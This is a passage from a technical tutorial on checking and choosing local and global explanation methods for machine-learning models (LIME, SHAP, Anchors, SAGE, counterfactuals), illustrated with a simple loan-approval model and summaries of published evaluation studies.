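A more complex model may need far too many rules. Twenty rules as narrow as the average anchor for the recidivism neural network would cover at most 22% of cases. A greedy search would favour broader rules, but the reader might still learn nothing about most cases. Anyone presenting a set of anchors should therefore report its joint coverage. Maximising joint coverage can also leave out a rare outcome. If a model approves only 2% of applicants, rules for approval add almost nothing to the total. Choosing a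 separate set for each outcome avoids this.

Rules with opposite predictions can also overlap. With quartile edges, one applicant in eight satisfies both the best rule for A, which predicts approval, and the best rule for B, which predicts refusal. Each of these applicants is an exception to one of the rules, so the precision threshold limits the overlap. If both rules had a precision of 0.95 on real applicants, the overlap could be at most 5% of the sum of their coverages.

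### Permutation importance and SAGE

Some measures are global from the start. *Permutation importance* shuffles one column, so that each case gets another case's value for that feature, and measures how much the model's errors increase. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, write it as:

PFIⱼ = (1/R) × Σᵣ L(f(X with column j shuffled), Y) − L(f(X), Y)

Here Y is the true outcomes, L is a measure of error, and R is the number of shuffles. Mean absolute SHAP does not need Y because it measures how much a feature changes the output, whether or not the change makes the prediction more accurate.

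The difference becomes clear if the loan model stays the same and the pattern of repayment changes. Taking L as the share of wrong predictions, with approval correct only for people who would repay, the results are:

| Who would repay | Permutation importance of income | Permutation importance of debt |
|---|---|---|
| exactly those whom the model approves | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| everyone with an income above 60 | 0.24 | 0 |
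| only those with an income above 60 and debt of 50 or more | 0 | −0.20 |

The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.24 and 0.20 in every row. They match permutation importance in the first row because this model is so simple, but the two measures generally have different units. In the second row, the lender refuses people for their debt although debt doesn't affect repayment. The SHAP value of 0.20 shows that the lender uses debt, while the permutation importance of zero shows that collecting debt data doesn't improve the decisions. In the last row, the model uses debt the wrong way round, so shuffling the debt values improves the predictions.

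A lender may find permutation importance hard to calculate, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Shuffling a feature's values can also create unrealistic cases, as marginal SHAP can.

*SAGE* (Shapley Additive Global importancE), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2020, applies the Shapley formula to predictive performance instead of a single output. Its value function measures how well the known features predict the outcome across all cases. If the model's decisions are always correct and performance is measured by squared error, knowing income alone reduces the error by 0.06, debt alone by 0.04 and both by 0.16. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives income 0.09 and debt 0.07, which add up to the full 0.16. Permutation importances don't add up this way. Shuffling income alone would make 24% of decisions wrong and shuffling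 debt alone 20%, but shuffling both independently would make 32% wrong, less than the sum of 44%.

### How stable a global ranking is

The loan figures use the whole population, but an analyst usually explains only a sample, and another sample may rank the features differently. Neuhof and Benjamini trained a boosted-tree model on bike-sharing data and ranked its features using samples of 50 cases. Over 1,000 samples, one ranking appeared 69.4% of the time, and another, which placed "working day" and "month" differently, appeared 29.1%.

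They propose giving each feature a range of ranks. A paired t-test compares the absolute SHAP values of every two features across the sample, with a correction for the number of tests. If rank 1 is the most important of p features, the range for a feature runs from

1 + the number of features significantly more important, to p − the number significantly less important.

With ten features, a feature that is significantly below two others and above five would have a range of 3 to 5. In simulations with a target confidence of 90%, the ranges contained all the true ranks in nearly 100% of experiments, so they are wider than they need to be.

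In the loan example, income would rank ahead of debt in about 97% of samples of 50 applicants, but the test would confirm that order at the 5% level in only about half of them. With samples of 200 applicants, the test would confirm it in nearly all of them.

This test assumes that the SHAP values are exact. Random errors in signed values tend to cancel when averaged, but taking absolute values first makes the errors add to a feature's apparent importance. If a feature's true SHAP value were always zero and the estimates had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, the mean absolute estimate would be about 0.03. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* derives confidence intervals that correct for estimation errors and for the kink in the absolute value at zero. Those intervals describe a feature's importance in the true relationship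 between the features and the outcome, not in a particular fitted model.

#### Retraining the model

Retraining a model can change its feature ranking much more than drawing another sample of cases. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) predicted whether medical shipments travelled by air or by surface transport, using 5,964 records and 47 features. They trained six types of model on 20 random splits of the data, explained 100 test shipments each time with KernelSHAP, and compared all 190 pairs of rankings for each type. They measured agreement over all features with a rank correlation, and agreement on the top five by dividing the number of features the two lists shared by the number of distinct features across both.

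| Model | Rank correlation, all 47 features | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | not quoted |
| Tree ensembles | 0.76–0.79 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Least stable neural network | not quoted | 0.38 |

The tree ensembles had the lower correlation because many features with almost no importance kept changing rank, while their top features were fairly stable. Different types of model had accuracies within four percentage points of one another, but the average overlap of their top five features was only 0.44, or about three shared features. The splits changed both the training data and the explained shipments, so retraining may not account for all of the variation.

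A high correlation over all features is therefore weak evidence that the top of the list is stable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average correlations between feature rankings across random seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks, using data from elite leagues. Those rankings were stable overall, but a reader who plans to act on the first three features also needs to know how much the top three overlap across seeds.

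*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) explains why correlated features are especially likely to swap places in importance rankings. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely mostly on the first and another on the second, with similar accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs, unless it leaves the two features tied. In 50 boosted-tree models of breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of pairs of models. Two others with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2%, because one was clearly more important.

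Part of that variation came from changing the test cases. Of the 435 pairs of features, 37% swapped places in more than a tenth of comparisons when the test cases varied. Only 23% did when the training and test data stayed the same and only the seed changed. Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP in a similar test, where 91% of pairs swapped that often under permutation importance and 41% did under SHAP.

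The problem does not occur in every dataset. Caraker and colleagues say that income and the debt-to-income ratio can swap places about half the time in a credit model, but in their own simulated credit data they did so 8% of the time. In data on 32,581 real loans, no pair of correlated features was unstable.

#### Averaging over several models

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the mean absolute SHAP values of at least 25 models, which they say reduces swaps to below 1%. But in their breast cancer results, the two measures of tumour size still swapped places in 30% of comparisons with 25 models. The rate was zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every set of 50 was presumably the same set.

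Averaging also changes what the ranking describes. A lender that uses one model has to explain that model, and an average over 24 others it never used may rank the features differently. The average is more useful to a researcher studying which features matter for the prediction task in general. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) suggests combining the models' predictions first and explaining the combined model. In its simulations, this gave more stable SAGE rankings than averaging separate explanations. If the lender also made its decisions with the combined model, the ranking would describe the model it uses.

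For a lender with a single model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting closely correlated features as a group, with a warning that their order may change after retraining. To calculate the group's importance, the analyst should add the signed SHAP values within each case before taking the absolute value. If income gets +0.3 and a correlated postcode score gets −0.2, the group moves the output by 0.1, not 0.5.

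## Checking an explanation before relying on it

LIME's explanation of B is misleading, but only someone who knows the lender's rule can see this directly. With a real black-box model, an analyst has to find such faults by testing the explanation. Five checks help, and each reveals faults that the others miss. The first is to run the explainer several times, because there is little point in testing an explanation further if it changes with the random seed.

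### 1. Repeat the explanation with new seeds

The analyst runs the same method on the same case perhaps 20 times, changing only the random seed, and reports the mean and standard deviation of each attribution. Twenty runs typically estimate the standard deviation to within about 16%, compared with about 35% for five runs.

Whether the spread is acceptable depends on the size of the difference someone wants to interpret. LIME gives A's debt a coefficient about 0.13 higher than A's income. With 5,000 samples, that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so debt ranks above income in practically every run. With 200 samples, the standard deviation would be about 0.10, and income would rank above debt in roughly one run in ten. More samples fix this, but halving the spread takes four times as many.

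In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of samples until the attributions no longer changed significantly. For LIME, this took 3,000 samples on both of their tabular datasets, which had seven and 20 features. KernelSHAP also needed 3,000 samples with 20 features, but with seven they could evaluate all 128 feature subsets and get exact values.

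Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, explained each of 100 cases 50 times, using four datasets and six types of model. They compared the lists of top features from different runs, using the same overlap measure as Balfaqih and Arief. On the dataset with ten features, KernelSHAP evaluated every set of features and always gave the same list. On the other datasets, which had 15, 30 and 279 features, KernelSHAP had to sample the sets, and its lists varied. SHAP's overlap scores were slightly higher than LIME's on average, but the researchers concluded that SHAP is not more stable in general.

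Patel (2026) found very little noise in KernelSHAP, but used 12 features and 1,500 of the 4,096 possible feature sets. With 30 features, there are about a billion sets, so 1,500 would be a far smaller share.

With Anchors, the analyst can run the method several times and count how often each rule appears. At Alibi's default settings, the debt limit in A's rule would vary from run to run, so a user who saw several runs would not mistake the limit from one of them for the lender's.

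Changing the seed may not change every source of variation. SHAP values depend on which cases are in the background data, so the analyst should also redraw those cases between runs. Repetition can't reveal an error that every run shares, such as the positive coefficient LIME would give B's income in all 20 runs.

### 2. Measure fidelity

For LIME, the quickest tests are to compare the surrogate's prediction with the model's output and to check the surrogate's R². Both reveal the poor fit for A. It is best to calculate R² on new samples, because it is inflated on the samples used to fit the surrogate. With 20 features and 200 samples, a surrogate fitted to pure noise would have an R² of about 0.10 on those samples, but none of that fit would carry over to new ones.

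An analyst who has explained many cases can also look for cases with identical explanations but different predictions. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the term *consistency* for the property that cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. LIME fails this test on A and B.

#### Why SHAP's sum proves little

KernelSHAP forces the SHAP values to have the right sum, so a correct sum is no evidence that the division between the features is right. A's SHAP values of 0.45 and 0.35 add up to 0.8, as they should, but so would 0.8 and 0, or 10 and −9.2. A wrong sum can reveal that someone used the wrong background data, confused log-odds with probabilities or left out some features. In one of Amparore and colleagues' examples, a random forest's output was 0.72, but the average output plus the four largest SHAP values came to only 0.67.

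To test SHAP near a case, Amparore and colleagues divided each SHAP value by the difference between the case's feature value and the background average, which gave a slope for each feature. They then measured how well the resulting linear model agreed with the forest on nearby samples. SHAP scored 0.38 and LIME 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. They acknowledge that this measure may favour LIME, which fits its surrogate to similar samples.

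The result was different on a test called *prescriptivity*, which uses the explanation to change the prediction. The test moves the case to the nearest point where the explanation's linear model predicts a change of class, then checks whether the real model's output is close to its own boundary there. SHAP did better than LIME on this case. When the test was repeated on 100 cases with six types of model, both methods did well on linear and logistic models but poorly on neural networks, nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines.

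Some of the failures may come from the conversion to slopes. B's income of 55 thousand is 5 thousand above the average but has a SHAP value of −0.30, which gives a slope of −0.06 per thousand. This slope implies that B could raise the model's output by earning less.

Different fidelity measures can also give conflicting results. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets with three types of model. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the output changes.

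The first measure changes features and checks whether the effect on the prediction matches the attributions. The best possible score is 1. Across groups defined by model performance and whether the predictions were correct, average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. Ablation has an advantage because this measure repeats almost the same calculation. A second measure, which removes features in order of importance, showed hardly any difference between the three methods.

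Pereira and colleagues tested LIME without binning, using only 200 samples and a very narrow neighbourhood, so its low scores may not apply to the usual tabular version. They also found that the quality of an explanation depended only weakly on how well the model predicted, so an accurate model doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

#### An anchor's precision on fresh samples

An anchor's reported precision comes from the same search that selected the rule, and that search tends to pick rules that did well by luck. Testing the rule on 1,000 new perturbed samples avoids this bias and estimates a precision near 0.95 to within about 1.4 percentage points. The analyst should also test the rule on real cases that the search did not use, because perturbed samples lose some of the correlations in the data. Narrow rules are hard to test on real cases because few cases match them. A rule that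 covers 1% of 5,000 cases applies to only 50, and even if all 50 get the expected prediction, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as 6%.

Someone with access to the model's internal structure can search for exceptions to an anchor without sampling. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translated boosted-tree models into logical constraints. A solver then determined whether any possible input satisfied an anchor but got a different prediction. In their introductory example, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor for that prediction is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

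The test was applied to five datasets, with 50 trees per class. LIME was included by treating the case's values on LIME's top features as a rule.

| Dataset | Anchors with an exception | LIME rules with an exception | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions in a rule without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
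| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

A rule fails this check if it has a single exception, even one with a combination of values that no real person could have, so these percentages are not error rates. Anchors aims only for a precision of 95% on its own samples. A's rule would also fail, because it covers a debt of exactly 50, which the lender refuses. Removing every exception makes rules longer. In the German credit data, they then have nine conditions on average, compared with about two for an anchor.

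In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) estimated how many possible inputs support an anchor, instead of looking for one exception. They encoded the model and the anchor as a logical formula and used a program to approximate the number of solutions. A count can distinguish a rule with one exception from a rule with thousands. But a plain count weights all combinations of values equally, including those that never occur, so the result can still differ from the anchor's precision on real cases.

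*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) addressed part of this problem by using background knowledge about how features are related. Across 62 datasets, the share of explanations that passed the formal test was mostly above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. The test only measures whether the listed features are sufficient for the prediction, so SHAP's higher share doesn't mean that its values were more accurate. A longer list is more likely to pass, and for all three methods, most of the explanations that passed contained unnecessary features.

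*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the 2018 Anchors experiments on the adult, recidivism and lending data. For every dataset and model, it found overlapping anchors that predict opposite outcomes. The models that predicted best tended to have the fewest of these. An analyst who already has many anchors can use such overlaps to find exceptions.

### 3. Move the case slightly

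The analyst changes one feature by a small amount, explains the new case and compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output. The analyst should try a change that stays inside the case's bin, one that crosses the nearest bin edge and, if possible, one that changes the prediction. For an applicant with a debt of 22, changing the income from 61 to 59 changes the decision, the SHAP values and the anchor (with decile edges and a beam width of ten), but not LIME's explanation. Changing it from 74 to 76 changes only LIME's explanation. Both results suggest a problem with LIME's quartile bins that the analyst could not find through repeated runs.

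An explanation can correctly change even when the output stays the same, because the model may respond to a feature differently on the two sides of the step. Querying the model at a few more incomes on each side would help to show whether it does.

The altered cases should be realistic. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Beyond single-model XAI*, 2025) create them by moving each numeric value about 5% of the way towards a typical case from a nearby cluster. They score robustness as the average rank correlation between the original case's explanation and those of the altered cases. Because they discard altered cases whose prediction differs from the original's, their score would not detect LIME's failure at 60. Rank correlation also ignores changes in the size of the features' importance scores that leave their order the same.

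Stability under small changes is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. In Pereira and colleagues' 2026 tests, LIME was much more stable than KernelSHAP, with average changes of 0.12 to 0.45 versus 0.89 to 1.46, but it usually scored lower on faithfulness. Some of the change in KernelSHAP's explanations may also be run-to-run variation. KernelSHAP used only 200 samples per explanation on datasets averaging 93 features, and none of the study's measures separates the effect of changing the case from the effect of drawing new samples. Explaining the original case several times first would give a baseline for run-to-run variation.

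### 4. Test the method on a model with a known answer

An analyst can add a column of random numbers to the data and remove it before each query reaches the model. The model cannot use this column, so any importance that an explanation gives it is an error. This check works even if the model is a black box. In the loan example, LIME with 5,000 samples would give the random column a coefficient that typically differs from zero by about 0.012. If a real feature has a coefficient of that size, the analyst can't distinguish it from noise.

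The random column tests only whether a method assigns importance to features that do not matter. The analyst can test whether the method misses features or limits that do matter by replacing the model with a simple rule and keeping the same data, bins and settings. The loan model is such a test, and LIME fails it with quartile bins.

Researchers have found errors in Anchors this way. *A Sea of Words* (2022) tested it on text with a model that ignored the word "indie", but the word still appeared in four anchors. The paper proves that an exhaustive search would not make this mistake, so the shortcuts in the default search are the suspected cause. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors on decision trees at the default precision of 0.95. The anchors often included features that did not appear on the case's path through the tree, and they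 were neither short nor precise enough. This happened whether the samples were based on the training data or drawn evenly from all possible values.

A method that passes may still fail on the real model, which is probably more complicated than the test rule. The rule should therefore include conditions that the analyst suspects are difficult for the method, such as a threshold between two bin edges or a column strongly correlated with one the rule doesn't use.

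### 5. Compare methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found disagreements. Nearly all of them thought that the sizes of attributions from different methods could not be compared. The researchers therefore measured disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and their signs. LIME and SHAP give the same signs for A but rank income and debt in opposite orders. For B, they also give income opposite signs.

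The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use a model's gradients. One dataset, COMPAS, described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit dataset, which has 20 features, and they disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regressions.

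Such scores need to be compared with what chance would produce. For COMPAS, the researchers counted how many of the top five features two methods shared. There are only seven features, so any two lists of five share at least three. The overlap therefore can't fall below 60%, and two random lists would overlap by 71% on average.

In a separate study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations that mostly disagreed and said which one they would rely on. Common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons shows whether an explanation matches the model. People who rely on intuition may even choose the wrong explanation, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look strange. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work,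 only two mentioned using a measure such as fidelity to resolve them.

#### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they may be measuring different things. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to differences in what each method treats as an absent feature, which reference it uses and where it draws its samples. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can have every property that people reasonably want.

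An analyst can find the cause of a disagreement by removing the differences between the methods one at a time, making them explain the same output, use the same data and, where possible, work with the same values or bins. If LIME's bins split income at 60 and debt at 50, the signs and order of its coefficients match SHAP's for both applicants, so the quartile bins caused the disagreement. The original difference was harmless for A, because the two methods had correctly measured different things, but it revealed a serious problem for B, because LIME's explanation had shown the reason for the refusal as a point in B's favour.

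Agreement between explanation methods does not prove them right either. LIME and marginal SHAP both query the model on unrealistic cases, so they can make similar mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, with the developer controlling how much they disagree. The resulting agreement may be genuine, but an auditor could no longer treat it as independent confirmation. People can also build a model so that its explanations look harmless, and all five checks may fail to detect this.

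### What to record beside every explanation

Another analyst should be able to reproduce the explanation and see how reliable it is. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach recommend keeping a versioned record of each method and stating whether each entry describes the theory or the software. This distinction matters for Anchors because Alibi's documentation and code do not always agree.

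The table gives a record for LIME's explanation of A, with the extra details that the other methods need.

| Item | LIME explanation of A | Extra details for SHAP or Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Model and output | version of the loan model; approval probability of 100% | SHAP: probability or log-odds |
| Method and version | LIME library, version number, bandwidth 1.06 | SHAP: KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP, marginal or conditional. Anchors: precision threshold, accepted risk, tolerance and beam width |
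| Bins | edges at 25, 50 and 75 for both features; quartiles | any binning done before the method ran |
| Background data | all applicants, used to set the bins and draw samples | SHAP: which cases, how many and how chosen |
| Seeds | 1 to 20 | SHAP: whether the background data changed between runs |
| Sample size | 5,000 per run | SHAP: number of feature sets. Anchors: number of samples used to test the final rule |
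| Result and spread | income 0.15, debt 0.28; standard deviation of about 0.015 for each | Anchors: how often each rule appeared |
| Fidelity | surrogate predicts about 0.5, model's output is 1; R² about 0.13 | Anchors: precision on fresh samples and on real cases, and coverage |

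## Matching the method to the question

An explanation can pass all five checks and still not answer the user's question. Padmanabhan and colleagues list a SHAP plot and LIME together under "Why did this specific patient receive this prediction?" But someone who asks why may want an account of the score, a guarantee, a way to change the outcome or a forecast of the next decision, and no single method supplies all four.

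### Five questions about a decision

| Question | What answers it | What only seems to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which features moved this score, and by how much? | SHAP, with a named background | LIME coefficients |
| What is enough to keep this decision? | Anchors, up to the rule's precision | the features with the largest SHAP values |
| What would change this decision? | a counterfactual search or direct queries | all three methods |
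| Would the model treat a similar case alike? | a query on that case, or an anchor that covers it | similar LIME charts |
| What will the model predict next? | an anchor, within its coverage, or a small tree that reproduces the outputs well | LIME coefficients applied to distant cases |

"By how much" can only be answered relative to a starting point. SHAP starts from the average output over the background data, which is 0.2 here, and A's SHAP values of 0.45 and 0.35 add up to the difference between that average and A's output of 1. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to this difference.

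A's SHAP values do not show how debt affects decisions in general. For that, Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend a *partial dependence plot*, which is made by setting a feature to the same value for everyone, averaging the model's outputs and repeating this for other values. In the loan model, the plot for debt would be at 0.4 for debts below 50 and at 0 from 50 up. An *individual conditional expectation* curve shows how the output for a single case changes as one feature varies. B's curve for debt is flat at 0, because no level of debt would get B approved. B's curve for income jumps from 0 to 1 at 60. B would learn more from these two curves than from the partial dependence plots.

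#### What is enough, and what would change it

A's largest SHAP value belongs to income, but an income above 60 leaves an applicant with only a 50% chance of approval. Anchors tests sufficiency directly, though only on samples. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a stricter notion. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose exact values guarantee the prediction whatever the others are, and from which nobody can drop a feature without losing the guarantee. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values. The table adds applicant C, who has an income of 15 and a debt of 85:

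| Applicant | Guarantees the decision | Could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | income and debt together | income alone, or debt alone |
| B | income alone | income alone |
| C | income alone, or debt alone | income and debt together |

For any model, every set in the middle column shares a feature with every set in the right-hand column for the same applicant. The sets list features but not amounts, so B would learn that income matters but not that the limit is 60. Proving a guarantee also requires access to the model's structure or its output for every possible input. Someone who can only query the model has to rely on an anchor's estimated precision.

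None of the three methods directly gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision. B's anchor marks where the guarantee of refusal ends, not where approval begins. SHAP's −0.30 for B's income points to the right feature without an amount. The tool for this question is a *counterfactual explanation*, a nearby case that gets a different prediction. In the version that Günther and colleagues call strong, the program finds the change v that solves

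minimise ‖v‖, subject to the decision at x + v being different from the decision at x

where x is the explained case and ‖v‖ is the size of the change. For B, the solution is a rise in income of just over 5 thousand.

The search should allow several features to change at once. An applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 60 cannot get approved by changing either feature alone, and the shortest route adds 5 thousand to income and takes 10 points off debt. The units also affect which change counts as smallest. A's nearest refusal is a 2 thousand fall in income, but if the lender recorded income in single units, that fall would count as 2,000 and the formula would select a 28-point rise in debt instead. Somebody has to decide how much income is equivalent to one point of debt. Practical programs also tend to return a weak counterfactual, which is a nearby case with a different decision that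 is not guaranteed to be the nearest.

#### Similar cases and the next case

The simplest way to find out whether the model treats a similar case alike is to query it on that case. LIME's charts can't replace the query, because A and B get the same chart but opposite decisions. Two cases with identical SHAP values do get the same output, because each case's values and the average output add up to its output, but calculating the second case's values already requires its output. An anchor is more useful here because it can be used to predict the model's output on cases that nobody has queried yet.

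Anchors is the natural choice for predicting the model's answer on a new case, as long as that case satisfies the rule. LIME's coefficients give a prediction for any case, which is helpful near the explained case but risky further away.

### How much a single explanation reveals

Günther and colleagues' paper treats an explanation as evidence about an unknown model. The reader starts with a set F of possible models, such as all decision trees with at most two levels of splits. Learning the prediction for input A rules out the models that give A a different prediction, and learning the explanation rules out those that would give A a different explanation. The explanation counts as *informative* if the models that remain after both steps form a less complex set than those that remain after the first.

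The measure of complexity is the Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) × Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here the xᵢ are n random cases, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E is the average over both. If F contains a model to match almost any pattern of signs, the complexity is high, and the reader learns very little from knowing that the model belongs to F. An explanation that rules out a few odd models without lowering the complexity is not informative.

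#### Why SHAP values fail the test for deep trees

A's SHAP values depend on the outputs for people with an income of exactly 62, the outputs for people with a debt of exactly 22, and the average output. Everyone else affects them only through the average. A deep enough tree could therefore refuse an applicant with an income of 63 and a debt of 21, who is better placed than A on both features, and approve equally many people elsewhere to keep A's SHAP values unchanged. Such a tree can put a tiny box around any applicant, so A's explanation is compatible with any pattern of decisions for a finite list of other people.

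The same problem arises with a *generalised additive model*, whose output is a sum of one function per feature. SHAP works best on these models, because each SHAP value is exactly the feature's function at the case being explained minus that function's average. But if the functions can be deep trees, you can't infer income's contribution at 63 from its contribution at 62.

The paper extends its negative results to any number of explanations. An analyst who plots the SHAP values of 200 applicants and sees a jump at 60 is assuming that the model's predictions don't vary unexpectedly between those applicants. The assumption is often reasonable, but it comes from the analyst, not from SHAP.

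These results need careful reading because no real tree has unlimited depth. Günther and colleagues prove that, for any fixed limit on depth, SHAP values are informative when n is large enough. The theorem doesn't establish how much a reader would learn about a tree with ten levels. It might be almost nothing, and the researchers name measuring the amount as the next step. They also accept that an explanation might be meant only to account for one decision. Their proofs don't show that A's 0.45 and 0.35 are wrong as a division of 0.8.

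#### Why a perfect anchor is different

If an anchor's precision is below 1, a deep enough tree could have exceptions anywhere under the rule. If the precision is exactly 1 and the rule covers a positive share of cases, the anchor is informative however deep the tree is, because it fixes the decision throughout a region. Strong counterfactuals are informative for the same reason. If A's nearest refusal is 2 units away, everyone closer to A is approved. Weak counterfactuals lack this guarantee and are uninformative for large classes of models.

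Sampling cannot prove that an anchor's precision is exactly 1. If an anchor holds in all 1,000 samples, its true rate of exceptions could still be about 0.3%. A's and B's anchors do have a precision of 1, but only someone who knows the loan rule can be sure of that.

The researchers suggest that developers supply what the explanation lacks, such as a limit on the model's complexity or a guarantee that explanations change little within a stated distance of the case. They doubt that current local explanations are suitable without such additions under the EU's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation in Article 86.

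### Inferring what a change would do

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied the more specific question of whether a reader can tell from an attribution how the output responds when one feature changes near the case. They considered two tasks. In *recourse*, the reader decides whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In *spurious feature* detection, the reader decides whether the output responds to a feature at all.

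Their theorem covers attributions that add up to the output minus the average, and that treat each feature separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP values have both properties. For any way of reading such attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where, in the recourse task, specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising a model that rises with the feature, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising one that doesn't. A reader who recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time will therefore recognise some of the others at most 20% of the time. A weighted coin does equally well.

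The reason is that a SHAP value also depends on outputs far from the case. Suppose that a score depends only on income, which is evenly spread from 0 to 100:

| Model | Output at 52 | Output at 62 | Output at 72 | Average output | SHAP value at 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises by 0.01 per thousand everywhere | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| falls by 0.01 per thousand from 52 to 72, and is 0.47 elsewhere | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.12 |

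For someone with an income of 62, income has a SHAP value of +0.12 in both models, but a small pay rise would help under one and hurt under the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model can have any combination of nearby behaviour and SHAP value if the class of possible models is flexible enough and the background data include cases outside the neighbourhood. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not. Anyone who knows that a model is linear can calculate the slope by dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average.

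A worst case may be rare, so the researchers also calculated an average for a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient. The sign of the SHAP value gave the wrong direction for 25% to 50% of the curves.

They then trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and tested the explanations on 20 cases per network. To find the right answer, they moved each numeric feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded the outputs. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, and the model's gradient sometimes did much better, but both also failed in many tests. The version of LIME they used sampled close to the case and fitted slopes to the feature values, unlike the default tabular version.

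The researchers were harder on SHAP than necessary in the recourse experiment, because they took a high SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That interpretation fails even for a linear model whenever the feature is below its average. The experiment is good evidence against this common interpretation, but the case against every other one depends on the theorem.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. B could ask for the decision at incomes of 56, 57 and so on, and would find the limit within six queries. How many queries are enough depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose that it changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and that somewhere inside a window of width δ it rises by ε and falls back again. That bump must be at least 2ε/L wide, so the chance that n random queries all miss it is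 at most

(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 0.02 per thousand, a window of 10 thousand and a bump of 0.05, each query has at least a 50% chance of landing on the bump, and five queries all miss it at most 3% of the time. The loan model's output jumps, so no such L exists for it, and any number of queries could miss a narrow exception. The number of queries needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. The paper's example with ten features needs roughly 20,000.

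### Can an irrelevant feature get the larger value?

Researchers including Huang and Marques-Silva have criticized SHAP on other grounds. They call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* gives an example with two yes-or-no features. The model returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it returns 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0. All four combinations are equally likely, and both features equal 1 in the case being explained.

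| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| SHAP value | 0 | 0.25 |

The value of x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. SHAP nonetheless gives x₁ a score of zero and assigns all the importance to x₂.

The problem can arise even with ordinary output values. Marques-Silva and Huang use a classifier with four yes-or-no features that returns 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Changing any one of the last three features would flip the output, but changing the first would not while the others stay at 0. Yet the first feature has the largest Shapley value, 0.172 compared with −0.120 for each of the others, because setting it to 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8.

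To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features:

| Problem | Functions with at least one such case |
|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.7% |
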